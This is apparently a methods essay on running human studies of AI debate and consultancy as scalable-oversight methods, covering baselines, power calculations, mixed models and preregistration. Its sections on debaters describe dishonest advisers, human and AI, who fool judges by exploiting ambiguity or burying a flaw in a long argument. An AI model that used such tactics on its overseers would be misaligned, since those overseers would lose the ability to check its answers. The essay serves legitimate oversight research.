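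Another option is open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is close to how people use AI systems now. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Experimenters who use this comparison should also report the accuracy of the model alone, because a judge who always agrees with the model will match its accuracy without evaluating anything.

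Barnes and colleagues had planned to show debates to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had seen no argument or only one. They replaced this comparison with a fixed target, which was that judges should identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The target was quicker to measure, and it suited their aim of finding a procedure in which honesty has a large and systematic advantage. But without a baseline, it doesn't show how much of a judge's success comes from the debate.

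### How often the adviser is wrong

In most studies of consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. The results of Rahman and colleagues show that this proportion strongly affects how consultancy compares with debate. In their pooled published figures, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. After debates, judges were right 70% of the time.

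If the consultant were right more often, say 75% of the time, and these rates stayed the same, judges would be right in 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72% of sessions. Accuracy after a debate would not change, because the judge always hears both sides.

| Consultant is right | Judge with consultant | Judge who always agrees with consultant | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 61% | 50% | 70% |
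| 75% of the time | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate scores 9 points higher than consultancy in the first row and 9 points lower in the last, though the judges are equally good at evaluating arguments in both. The two methods are level when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. The real change is probably larger than the table shows, because judges who know that an adviser is usually right will trust it more, including when it is wrong.

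Kenton and colleagues therefore call a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) agrees that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. But the paper also explains why a realistic error rate can mislead. If the judge believes whatever the AI says, and the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is 90% accurate even though it involves no oversight.

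They propose to measure how much better an adviser scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, a truthful consultant persuaded the judge 84% of the time and an untruthful one 63% of the time, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, a difference of 40 points. How often advisers happen to be truthful affects neither figure. If the reward is simply the judge's verdict, each difference is also exactly twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50% when half the advisers are wrong. So the half-wrong consultant is the right comparison for finding out which procedure gives an AI system in training more reason to be truthful. (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculate their measure from the judge's stated probabilities, for which this shortcut does not hold.)

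To test whether a user should consult a debate or just ask the model, researchers should use an adviser that is wrong about as often as the real model. But mistakes will then be rare in the data. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant answered four questions and the model was wrong about one, so only one answer per person shows whether people catch its mistakes. Whatever the error rate, researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so that readers can do the calculation above for the error rate that interests them.

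### People or models as debaters

A debate tests the judge only if somebody argues well for the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues used people as debaters, and those on the dishonest side found ways to win that had little to do with physics. One was to exploit an ambiguity, which led Barnes and colleagues to propose cross-examination. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, but not in a way that makes the water spill over. It could also mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement would have to increase for the water to spill over, but doesn't. The debater used whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking. Opponents could not reliably get this across in a few hundred characters to a judge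 who was already confused.

Debaters could also win by constructing a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere in it. The rules treated an argument as correct unless the opponent could show where it failed, so an honest debater who knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the faulty step lost. Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, but Barnes and colleagues had no remedy for this problem when they wrote. People found both problems by trying to beat the rules. A study with a few hundred ordinary transcripts might have missed them, since it measures how judges cope with typical arguments.

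Michael and colleagues compared human and AI debaters in 2023. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges in 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people (p = 0.04). When GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

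Consultancy with GPT-4 seems to have looked safe because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people. Human consultants who defended a false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a false answer than when it defended the true one (87% against 74%), perhaps because its clumsy lies helped them identify the true answer.

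Today's models argue much better, but developers train them to be truthful. A model that has to defend a falsehood may therefore end up arguing something close to its opponent's position, leaving the judge with two versions of the same claim. Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5, required each debater to keep to a consistent general position. For example, a debater claiming that the United States merely researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s had to argue as though no such aircraft had ever worked. This rule makes the disagreement clear, but it may also force the dishonest debater into a less plausible story than it would tell without the rule.

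### Balancing order, side and starting point

If the honest debater always spoke last, a judge's preference for the last speaker would look like a preference for the truth. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time and presented every debate in both orders, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random. They also noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge.

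Conditions should also run over the same period. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, and the group of debaters changed during the study. The judges had more practice by the time they met consultants, which should have favored consultancy, but the effect of the change in debaters is unknown. They ran partial checks for such differences, but these are a poor substitute for random assignment.

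Even a balanced design can produce groups that differ by chance. In the between-participant experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged a single debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges in the debate condition (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy condition. The groups thus started 10 points apart, and the size of the effect depends on what one compares:

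| Comparison | Difference in favour of debate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 |

Debate clearly beats consultancy on only one of the two measures, according to the intervals calculated here from the published counts. The change in accuracy allows for the different starting points, but it likely exaggerates the benefit if the debate group's low start was partly bad luck, because some people who guessed wrong the first time will guess right the second. Two other groups read debates from the same collection and answered again on their own before joining a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so the benefit of reading a debate is probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

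### Pay, practice and consent

A good payment rule rewards participants for reporting their confidence honestly as well as for being right. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them with this formula, where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who is 80% sure of an answer and reports 80% scores −0.32 if the answer is right and −2.32 if it is wrong, an average of −0.72 before the penalty for length. Reporting 99% instead adds almost nothing when the answer is right but scores −6.64 when it is wrong, so the average falls to −1.34. Saying 50% at the outset and stopping always scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the three other conditions, where judges would have scored better by doing that. Those judges were right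 at least 74% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have shown that they were overconfident and took too many rounds. The judges were paid by the hour whatever their score, and competed only for places on a leaderboard.

There is little evidence on how much money matters. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no effect on accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether an AI system did better by imitating their questioning strategy, so it rewarded correct answers only indirectly. In their second study, they gave some participants AI-written research advice. The advice slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 people, who earned a flat fee per question. It made no clear difference among the next 39, who could also earn $15 for each correct answer. They also changed the instructions for the second group, which was small,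 so this is weak evidence that bonuses matter.

A study with well-paid judges shows what people can do when they try, so a developer whose annotators earn a fixed amount per comparison should expect worse judgments from them.

Michael and colleagues found that, in human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument in 38% of cases and had stopped after a single round in 25%. Training could correct both problems. Some experimenters therefore include a practice round with immediate feedback, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Michael and colleagues went further and revealed the correct answer after every session, because they wanted to see debate at its best. With repeated feedback, however, judges may learn the habits of particular debaters and do worse with new ones.

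Before the task, participants need to know its purpose, how long it takes, what will happen to their data and that they can withdraw. Carro and colleagues told their participants all this and obtained approval from an ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires. What participants hear about the adviser matters for the experiment as well as for consent, because it affects how they read the adviser's answers. Recchia and colleagues said that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who hears this will read its answers differently from someone who expects lies half the time.

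Debriefing matters more in this research than in most online studies, because the experimenter has a skilled adviser argue for falsehoods. In 140 sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, the judge began with the right answer about a COVID-19 claim and the consultant argued against it. In 71 of them, the judge ended with the wrong answer. Participants should leave such a study knowing which claims were false. They should also learn anything the experimenter withheld. Carro and colleagues, for example, did not tell their discussion groups at the time whether the others in the chat were people or language models. If feedback between questions would affect later answers, the debriefing can wait until after the last question.

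### Do the human studies conflict?

The main results from human judges look inconsistent side by side.

| Study | Judges | Adviser is right | Accuracy with adviser alone | Accuracy with debate or other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, 250 sessions | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | same pool, 163 sessions | 50% | 80% | 78% |
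| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, 896 sessions | about 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people | 75% | 69% | 73%, with an argument for each answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 people | 75% | 74% | 73%, with research advice |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 people | 50% | 49% | 58% |

The case for a real conflict starts from debate's assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. If that is right, hearing the best argument for each answer should help almost any judge. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants a GPT-4 argument for each answer before they chatted with the weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers had predicted that these participants would improve more than the others, but found no evidence that they did. Both groups finished slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting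 GPT-3.5's own answer. GPT-4's debates in 2023 did not help either. Where debate did help, judges remained far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted.

One argument that the studies answer different questions is that their advisers were not equally reliable. Michael et al., Rahman et al. and Carro et al. all asked whether an opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right. Recchia et al. asked whether extra help improves on a model that is usually right. To beat such a model, judges have to reject its mistakes without also rejecting its correct answers. The paired arguments may have helped judges reject mistakes, since participants who saw them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. The overall result also leaves room for a useful benefit, because the two groups finished 4 points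 apart with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and then gave a verdict. The extra help was a list of questions to look into, so the study did not test debate. Experts thought that only about 40% of those questions were likely to be useful. The more important result, which concerns open consultancy itself, is that participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. Ten people who did the research with no AI help were right 73% of the time, about as often as everybody else.

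The second case is stronger for most of the table, but it can't explain why debate helped in the study by Rahman and colleagues and not with GPT-4 in the study by Michael and colleagues. Both studies used AI debaters and an adviser who was wrong about half the time, and accuracy after debate was similar, at 70% and 78%. The largest difference was in judges' accuracy with a consultant who argued for a falsehood, which was 87% in the Michael study and 37% in the later Rahman study. The tasks also differed, so better lying by newer models is only one possible explanation. But the results disagree mostly about how dangerous a single dishonest adviser is, and much less about how well people judge debates.

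None of these studies compared a full debate with open consultancy, in which a model argues for its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. A year later, Carro and colleagues again used a consultant who was wrong half the time. A direct test would randomly assign judges to a debate, a consultant who is wrong half the time, or open consultancy. It would use the same questions in all three conditions and report accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong.

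## Choosing the sample size

With 172 judges, Carro and colleagues could not tell whether judges are more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, because the interval around their estimate was about 30 points wide. A researcher can estimate the width of such an interval before recruiting anybody and choose the number of judges accordingly.

### Power and false positives

A significance test can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no effect, or a false negative, which is a non-significant result when there is one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so a study with 80% power, the usual target, has a 20% risk of missing an effect of that size.

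Power depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value. At the 5% level, an estimated difference between two conditions is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all studies would fall short of this threshold by chance. For 80% of studies to reach it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

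Suppose that n judges in each condition answer one question each, and that their true accuracies are p1 and p2. The standard error of the difference is the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample. Telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 judges per condition. Telling 60% from 65% takes 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 per condition.

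| True accuracies | Judges per condition, 80% power | Judges per condition, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 105 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 473 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,468 | 1,965 |

Psychologists used to choose sample sizes by rules of thumb, and *Power to Detect What* gives the example of 20 observations per condition. With 20 judges per condition, a study would detect the difference between 60% and 70% only about 10% of the time.

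Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, argues that the conventional 80% power lacks a solid justification and that researchers who weighed the consequences would more often choose 90% or 95%. He also points out that a researcher who lowers the significance threshold to compensate for testing several hypotheses must use that lower threshold when planning the sample size. Four tests at 1.25% each would raise the required number of judges from 353 to about 502. The formula counts only usable judges, so a researcher who expects to exclude 10% should recruit about 392 to keep 353.

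### The smallest effect worth detecting

Lakens considers it best to base a sample size on a stated smallest effect of interest. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, similarly recommends planning for an effect that the researcher would regret missing. For an oversight algorithm, the target effect should be the smallest one that would change how a developer builds or uses the algorithm.

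For example, suppose that judges are right 60% of the time with a consultant, and that one debate takes as much of their time as three consultancies. A developer could instead run three consultancies with different judges and take the majority verdict, which would be right 65% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. Debate is then worth adopting only if it adds more than 5 percentage points, so the study needs about 1,470 judges per condition. If a debate took as long as seven consultancies, the majority would be right 71% of the time, so debate would have to add 11 points and about 290 judges per condition would be enough. Voting helps less when judges share a bias, so a smaller gain would justify debate and the study would need more judges to detect it.

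A significant result in such a study shows only that the gain from debate is above zero. If the true gain is exactly 5 points, about half of all estimates will be below 5. Showing that the gain exceeds 5 points requires the whole confidence interval to be above 5, which takes either more judges or a true gain well above 5.

The same method applies to the prediction that people who choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, choose A over C 88% of the time. Suppose a developer decides that a true rate of 84% would be different enough to matter. About 560 choices between A and C would give 80% power if the 88% were exact, but it is calculated from two estimated rates, so the sample size must also account for their errors. With β = 1, a choice rate p implies a gap in value of ln(p / (1 − p)), and the squared standard error of that gap is 1 / [n × p(1 − p)], where n is the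 number of choices for each pair. At a true rate of 84%, the gap between A and C is 0.33 smaller than the sum of the other two gaps, and the squared standard errors of the three gaps add up to 17.6/n. The study therefore needs 7.85 × 17.6 / 0.33², or roughly 1,260 independent choices for each of the three pairs.

### Why a pilot should not supply the effect size

Many researchers take the expected effect from a small pilot or a published study. *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) examined 580 preregistrations from 2024 that gave some reason for their sample size. Of these, 84 relied on a pilot or an earlier study, 166 cited costs or other constraints, and 246 did not say where their assumptions came from. Liu and Yamamoto prove that power calculated from a pilot is biased even when the pilot's estimate of the effect is not. Their simulations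 suggest that such calculations are usually too uncertain to be useful.

In the debate example, suppose that the true accuracies are 60% and 70%, and that a pilot has 50 judges per condition. The pilot's standard error is 9.5 points, so the estimated difference could easily be 0.5 or 19.5 points. A researcher who believes the higher estimate will recruit about 83 judges per condition and have 27% power to detect the real difference. One who believes the lower estimate will calculate that the study needs more than 100,000 judges per condition and give up. *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* describes a resulting bias. Researchers can afford to follow up only the pilots with large estimates, so the studies they run tend to be based on estimates that are too high.

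Published effects have a similar problem. They are overestimates on average because journals prefer significant results, as Simonsohn (2013) points out in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*. Standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by the spread of the data, are also hard to apply to a different design. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) reanalysed a word recognition experiment and got a standardised effect of 0.19 when they averaged each person's responses over 20 words, and 0.87 when they averaged over 420, although the underlying effect was 16 milliseconds in both cases. Stating the smallest effect of interest in percentage points is safer.

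Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object that the true effect may be smaller than the smallest important one, so the study would have less power than its planners think. Lakens argues that nobody can guarantee power for the true effect, because nobody knows its size. Lakens's view seems right for choosing between algorithms, since missing a 2-point gain does little harm if only a gain above 5 points would change the decision.

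A pilot can still show how long the task takes, whether people understand it, and how much responses vary between people and between items.

### Doubling the difference with a mirrored design

Sometimes a researcher can make the difference between conditions larger instead of recruiting more people. Suppose that a rhetorical trick moves verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side uses it, as Liu and colleagues estimated in their detective-story debates, and that judges would otherwise choose each side half the time. If side A uses the trick in one condition and neither side uses it in the other, judges choose side A 58.6% and 50% of the time, and detecting the difference takes about 523 judges per condition. In a mirrored design, side A uses the trick in one condition and side B uses it in the other. Judges then choose side A 58.6% and 41.4% of the time, a difference of 17.2 points, and 129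 judges per condition are enough.

With 148 judges per condition, the mirrored design has a standard error of 5.7 points. The true difference is 3.0 standard errors, which is 1.04 above the threshold of 1.96, so the power is about 85%. If the researcher used four kinds of trick and tests each one separately, with 37 judges per condition, the standard error doubles to 11.5 points. The true difference is then only 1.5 standard errors, and power falls to about 32%, so the gain from mirroring is lost.

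The mirrored comparison measures only the average of the two shifts. A trick that moved verdicts 17.2 points for side A and did nothing for side B would give the same result as one that moved them 8.6 points for each side. The researcher would need a condition without the trick to distinguish the two cases.

### Repeated judgments from the same people

Everything so far assumes that each judgment comes from a different person. Asking each person for many judgments is cheaper, but they are not independent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this dependence as the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If each person gives m judgments, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent judgments by a factor called the design effect:

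design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 500 judgments from 10 people and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The data carry as much information as 500 / 5.9, or about 85, independent judgments.

| People | Judgments each | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.9 | 85 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.1 | 455 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

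At this ICC, no person can contribute more than 10 judgments' worth of information, however long they work.

The design effect applies when a researcher estimates an average across people, such as the overall accuracy of judges, or compares conditions that contain different people. It does not apply to a within-participant comparison with equal numbers of judgments in both conditions, because each person's general accuracy cancels out, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). If the 10 people gave 25 judgments in each condition, and the effect were the same for all of them, their 500 judgments would give the same precision as about 556 independent ones. But if debate helps some people more than others, only adding more people will average out that variation.

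### Items are a sample too

A researcher who tests debate on eight questions usually wants to know whether it works on other questions too. The questions are then a sample, just as the judges are. Adding judges makes the result for these eight questions more precise, but another eight might still give a different result. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments…*, showed that as more people take part, power approaches a maximum set by the items (here, the questions), which is often well below 100%.

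Suppose debate adds 10 points of accuracy on average across all the questions a researcher could have used, but the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with unlimited judges, the average gain over q questions has a standard error of 15 / √q. The following figures also account for the uncertainty in estimating that standard deviation from only a few questions.

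| Questions | Standard error with unlimited judges | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 points | 37% |
| 16 | 3.8 points | 70% |
| 32 | 2.7 points | 95% |

Ignoring the variation between questions makes the result look stronger than it is. Suppose that debate has no benefit on average, but that its effect varies between questions as before. A researcher tests eight questions with 1,470 judges per condition and analyses the judgments as if the judges were a sample but the questions were not. The eight questions will probably favour one condition by a few points by chance, and with that many judges the difference will often be statistically significant. The risk of a false positive is about 53% instead of the intended 5%.

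Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. When people and items vary about equally, adding to the smaller sample usually helps more. Giving different people different items also helps. If 30 people judge 15 items each, giving everyone a different set raises the total from 15 items to 450. However, writing 450 debate questions with known answers and plausible false alternatives is rarely possible. A compromise is to split the people into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45, with no extra work for any participant.

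A mixed-effects model is the standard way to analyse such data. It estimates the average effect of the condition while letting people differ in their general accuracy and in how much they gain from debate, and letting items differ in their difficulty and in how much debate helps. The model treats these individual values as draws from a wider population, estimates how much they vary, and increases the standard error of the average effect to match. Researchers have to decide which kinds of variation to include. Leaving out variation between items in the gain from debate, when it exists, makes false positives more likely, but estimating many kinds of variation from a small study can reduce power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) examines this trade-off with simulated data.

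A researcher who cares only about the eight questions can leave items out of the model, but the conclusion then applies only to those questions.

### Simulating the study

For simple designs with a numerical outcome, a formula can account for variation among both people and items. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) tested one for an experiment with 25 items and a target of 90% power. In simulated data, the actual power was between 87.8% and 90.2%. Most studies of oversight record choices, often in unbalanced designs, and for these, simulating the whole experiment is easier. Here is a simulation for a study comparing debate with consultancy, with 100 judges and 24 questions.

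1. Assume a choice rule. Let the probability of a correct verdict be 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with

   x = 0.63 + ability − difficulty + c × (0.44 + person's extra gain + item's extra gain)

   where c is ½ for debate and −½ for consultancy. For an average judge and question, this gives 60% accuracy with consultancy and 70% with debate.

2. Generate people and items. Draw each judge's ability from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and their extra gain from one with standard deviation 0.3. Draw each question's difficulty with standard deviation 0.8 and its extra gain with standard deviation 0.5.

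3. Assign the questions as in the real study. For instance, give each judge 12 different questions, six per condition, and use every question equally often in both conditions.

4. Generate the verdicts. Calculate the probability for each judgment, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record a correct verdict if the number is below the probability.

5. Fit the planned mixed-effects model and record whether the effect of debate is significant.

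6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points when power is near 80%.

If power is too low, researchers can change the number of judges or questions and run the simulation again. Brysbaert and Stevens give working R code for this kind of model.

Two checks catch most mistakes. If 0.44 is replaced by zero, about 5% of the simulated studies should be significant. If every standard deviation is set to zero and 353 judges per condition answer one question each, a simple comparison of the two accuracies should have about 80% power, as in the formula. Variation between people and items pulls both average accuracies towards 50%, here to about 58% and 67%, so a researcher who wants a full 10-point difference has to raise the 0.44 to about 0.51.

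The standard deviations in step 2 are guesses, and the result can depend heavily on them. Wickelmaier describes a power simulation as an answer to a "what if" question, and advises researchers to assume more variation than they expect. He also recommends simulation because it requires researchers to specify exactly how they think the data arise. In a study that tests an assumption of RLHF, a researcher can replace the rule in step 1 with the Bradley-Terry formula plus a suspected violation, such as a bonus for longer answers, and see how often the planned analysis detects the violation.

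### Interactions and extra conditions

An interaction means that the size of one effect depends on something else, for example that debate helps trained judges more than untrained ones. Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting the average effect, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each estimated from half the sample, which doubles the standard error. If debate adds 15 points for trained judges and 5 for untrained ones, the interaction is 10 points, the same size as the average effect, and detecting it takes four times as many judges. If the gains are 12.5 and 7.5 points, the interaction is only 5 points, and detecting it takes sixteen times as many.

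The study by Liu and colleagues was too small to show which of its four kinds of trick works best. The estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 points (standard error 5.5) to 11.1 points (standard error 5.8). If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of about 8 points. Detecting a real 4-point difference would take around thirty times as many judges.

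The choice of scale can also determine whether there is an interaction. Suppose that debate raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on hard questions and from 85% to 90% on easy ones. In percentage points, debate helps twice as much on the hard questions. On the scale of x in the simulation, which most mixed-effects models of choices use, it helps slightly more on the easy ones (0.46 against 0.41). The researcher should choose the scale on which the difference would matter for the algorithm.

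Extra conditions also reduce power if the total number of judgments stays the same. When Brysbaert and Stevens added an intermediate condition to their word-recognition data, power with 40 people and 78 words fell from 80% to 75%. It rose to 83% when they added enough words to keep the number per condition the same.

### Stopping early

Recruiting in stages can save money, but testing for significance at each stage raises the risk of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end gives an overall risk of about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests the risk is about 14%, and it keeps growing with each additional test.

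A sequential design keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by using a stricter threshold each time the researcher tests the data. With two tests, one valid rule is to require p < 0.0294 both times. To detect the difference between 60% and 70% with 80% power, the researcher tests after 196 judges per condition and, if the result is not yet significant, continues to 392. A fixed design needs 353, but if the difference is real, the sequential study has a 46% chance of stopping halfway and needs about 301 judges per condition on average. If debate makes no difference, the study almost always runs to the end, so researchers often add a rule for stopping when a significant result has become unlikely.

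The researcher has to fix the number of looks and the thresholds before starting. Pausing to check that the software works does not count as a look, as long as nobody compares the conditions.

### Exaggerated estimates from small studies

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the mirrored design with 37 judges per condition, the true shift is 8.6 points, but an estimate is significant only if it reaches about 11.2. Every significant estimate in favour of the trick is therefore too high. These estimates average 15 points, which is 1.7 times the true value. Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, a significant result also has a substantial chance of being in the wrong direction.

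A sample of almost 3,000 people can be far too small when the effect is small. A study of 2,972 people reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

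This calculation needs an outside estimate of the true effect, which is hard to get. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025) quotes Gelman as saying that he values such calculations mainly for their rhetorical force and would not use them in practice. Still, the exaggeration follows arithmetically from selecting results by significance. A sequential study that stops at its first look has the same problem, because it stops early only when the estimate is large. A developer who adopts debate because of such a result should expect a smaller gain than the study reported.

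## Preregistering the study

A researcher who can choose among several analyses of the same data is likely to choose one that looks strong partly by chance, so the reported result will be exaggerated or false. Preregistration limits that choice because, before seeing the data, the researcher files a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, sample, exclusions and analysis, usually on a public site such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can later compare the plan with the published paper.

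### How flexible analysis produces false positives

Suppose a researcher compares debate with consultancy on both measures from the study by Carro and colleagues, final accuracy and change in accuracy, and debate actually makes no difference. Each test has a 5% risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the risk of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. But they overlap because both use the final verdict. If judges' first and final verdicts correlate at 0.5, so do the two test results, and the risk is about 9%. Because either measure is easy to defend, the researcher could report only the significant one without feeling dishonest.

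Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated four such choices in experiments where no effect existed, starting from 20 participants per condition. The middle column shows what each choice would look like in a study of debate.

| Choice left open | Possible equivalent in a study of debate | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | Accuracy and confidence | 9.5% |
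| Add 10 people per condition if the first test fails | The same | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | Adjust for debating experience | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | Debate, consultancy and open consultancy | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The combined risk is larger than the sum of the four separate risks because the researcher can combine the choices, testing each outcome in each pair of conditions, with and without the adjustment. Even at the stricter 1% level, the four choices together produce a false positive 21.5% of the time.

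Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. When the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). Legitimate statistics had led to the impossible conclusion that listening to a song made people younger.

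Researchers have similar freedom in choosing which data to exclude. In roughly 30 articles that Simmons and colleagues reviewed, most researchers discarded responses that were too fast, but their cutoffs included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, as well as the fastest 2.5% of responses. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result.

Their remedy was mostly disclosure. Researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance, list every measure and condition, and report the results with any excluded data put back and without statistical adjustment. Preregistration adds a record of which decisions were made before seeing the data. *Big little lies* later compiled and simulated 12 ways of fishing for significance, and noted that fields with sophisticated models may have others of their own. For example, researchers studying preference models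 could add a lapse rate, or give each person a separate β, until the model they favour performs best.

Repeating the study with the same analysis also helps, as *Accumulating evidence across studies* argues from simulations. If no effect exists and a researcher can choose from ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant in a single study is 40%, but the chance that the same analysis is significant in two studies, and in the same direction, is about 1.2%.

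### What the plan should fix

A study could test whether differences in value add up as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. Each participant would compare all three pairs in each of 20 sets of three answers, drawn from a pool of 60 sets.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Preference model and free parameters | One value per answer, β = 1 for everybody, no lapse rate |
| Primary outcome | Observed minus predicted share choosing A over C, averaged over the 60 sets |
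| Exclusions | First, single choices made in under 2 seconds; then, people with fewer than 50 choices left |
| Ties and "can't tell" | "Same" counts as half a choice for each answer; "can't tell" is left out and its frequency reported |
| Unit of analysis | The single choice, with variation between people and between sets in the model |
| Multiple tests | One primary test; a correction for separate tests by type of prompt |
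| Stopping rule | 300 people, with no test before the last one finishes |
| Result against the assumption | The whole 95% interval is more than 4 points from zero; if it is entirely within 4 points, the formula is adequate; anything else is inconclusive |

The last entry keeps a non-significant result from being counted as support for the formula. It must also state which assumption a failure would count against. This plan pools everyone's choices, so a failure would refute RLHF's combination of the formula with the assumption that people share values, but the formula could still hold for each person separately. Crüwell and Evans (2021), in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, warn that researchers who don't separate a model's central assumptions from its convenient ones can reclassify a central assumption as convenient when it fails.

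Crüwell and Evans wrote a preregistration template for studies that use a mathematical model of behaviour to measure something, such as how cautious people are. Researchers use it to specify the exact form of the model, the estimation method, the parameters that may differ between conditions, and every planned robustness check. Crüwell and Evans also advise researchers to write "only" wherever they mean it, because a plan to exclude people who answer too fast does not by itself rule out other exclusions.

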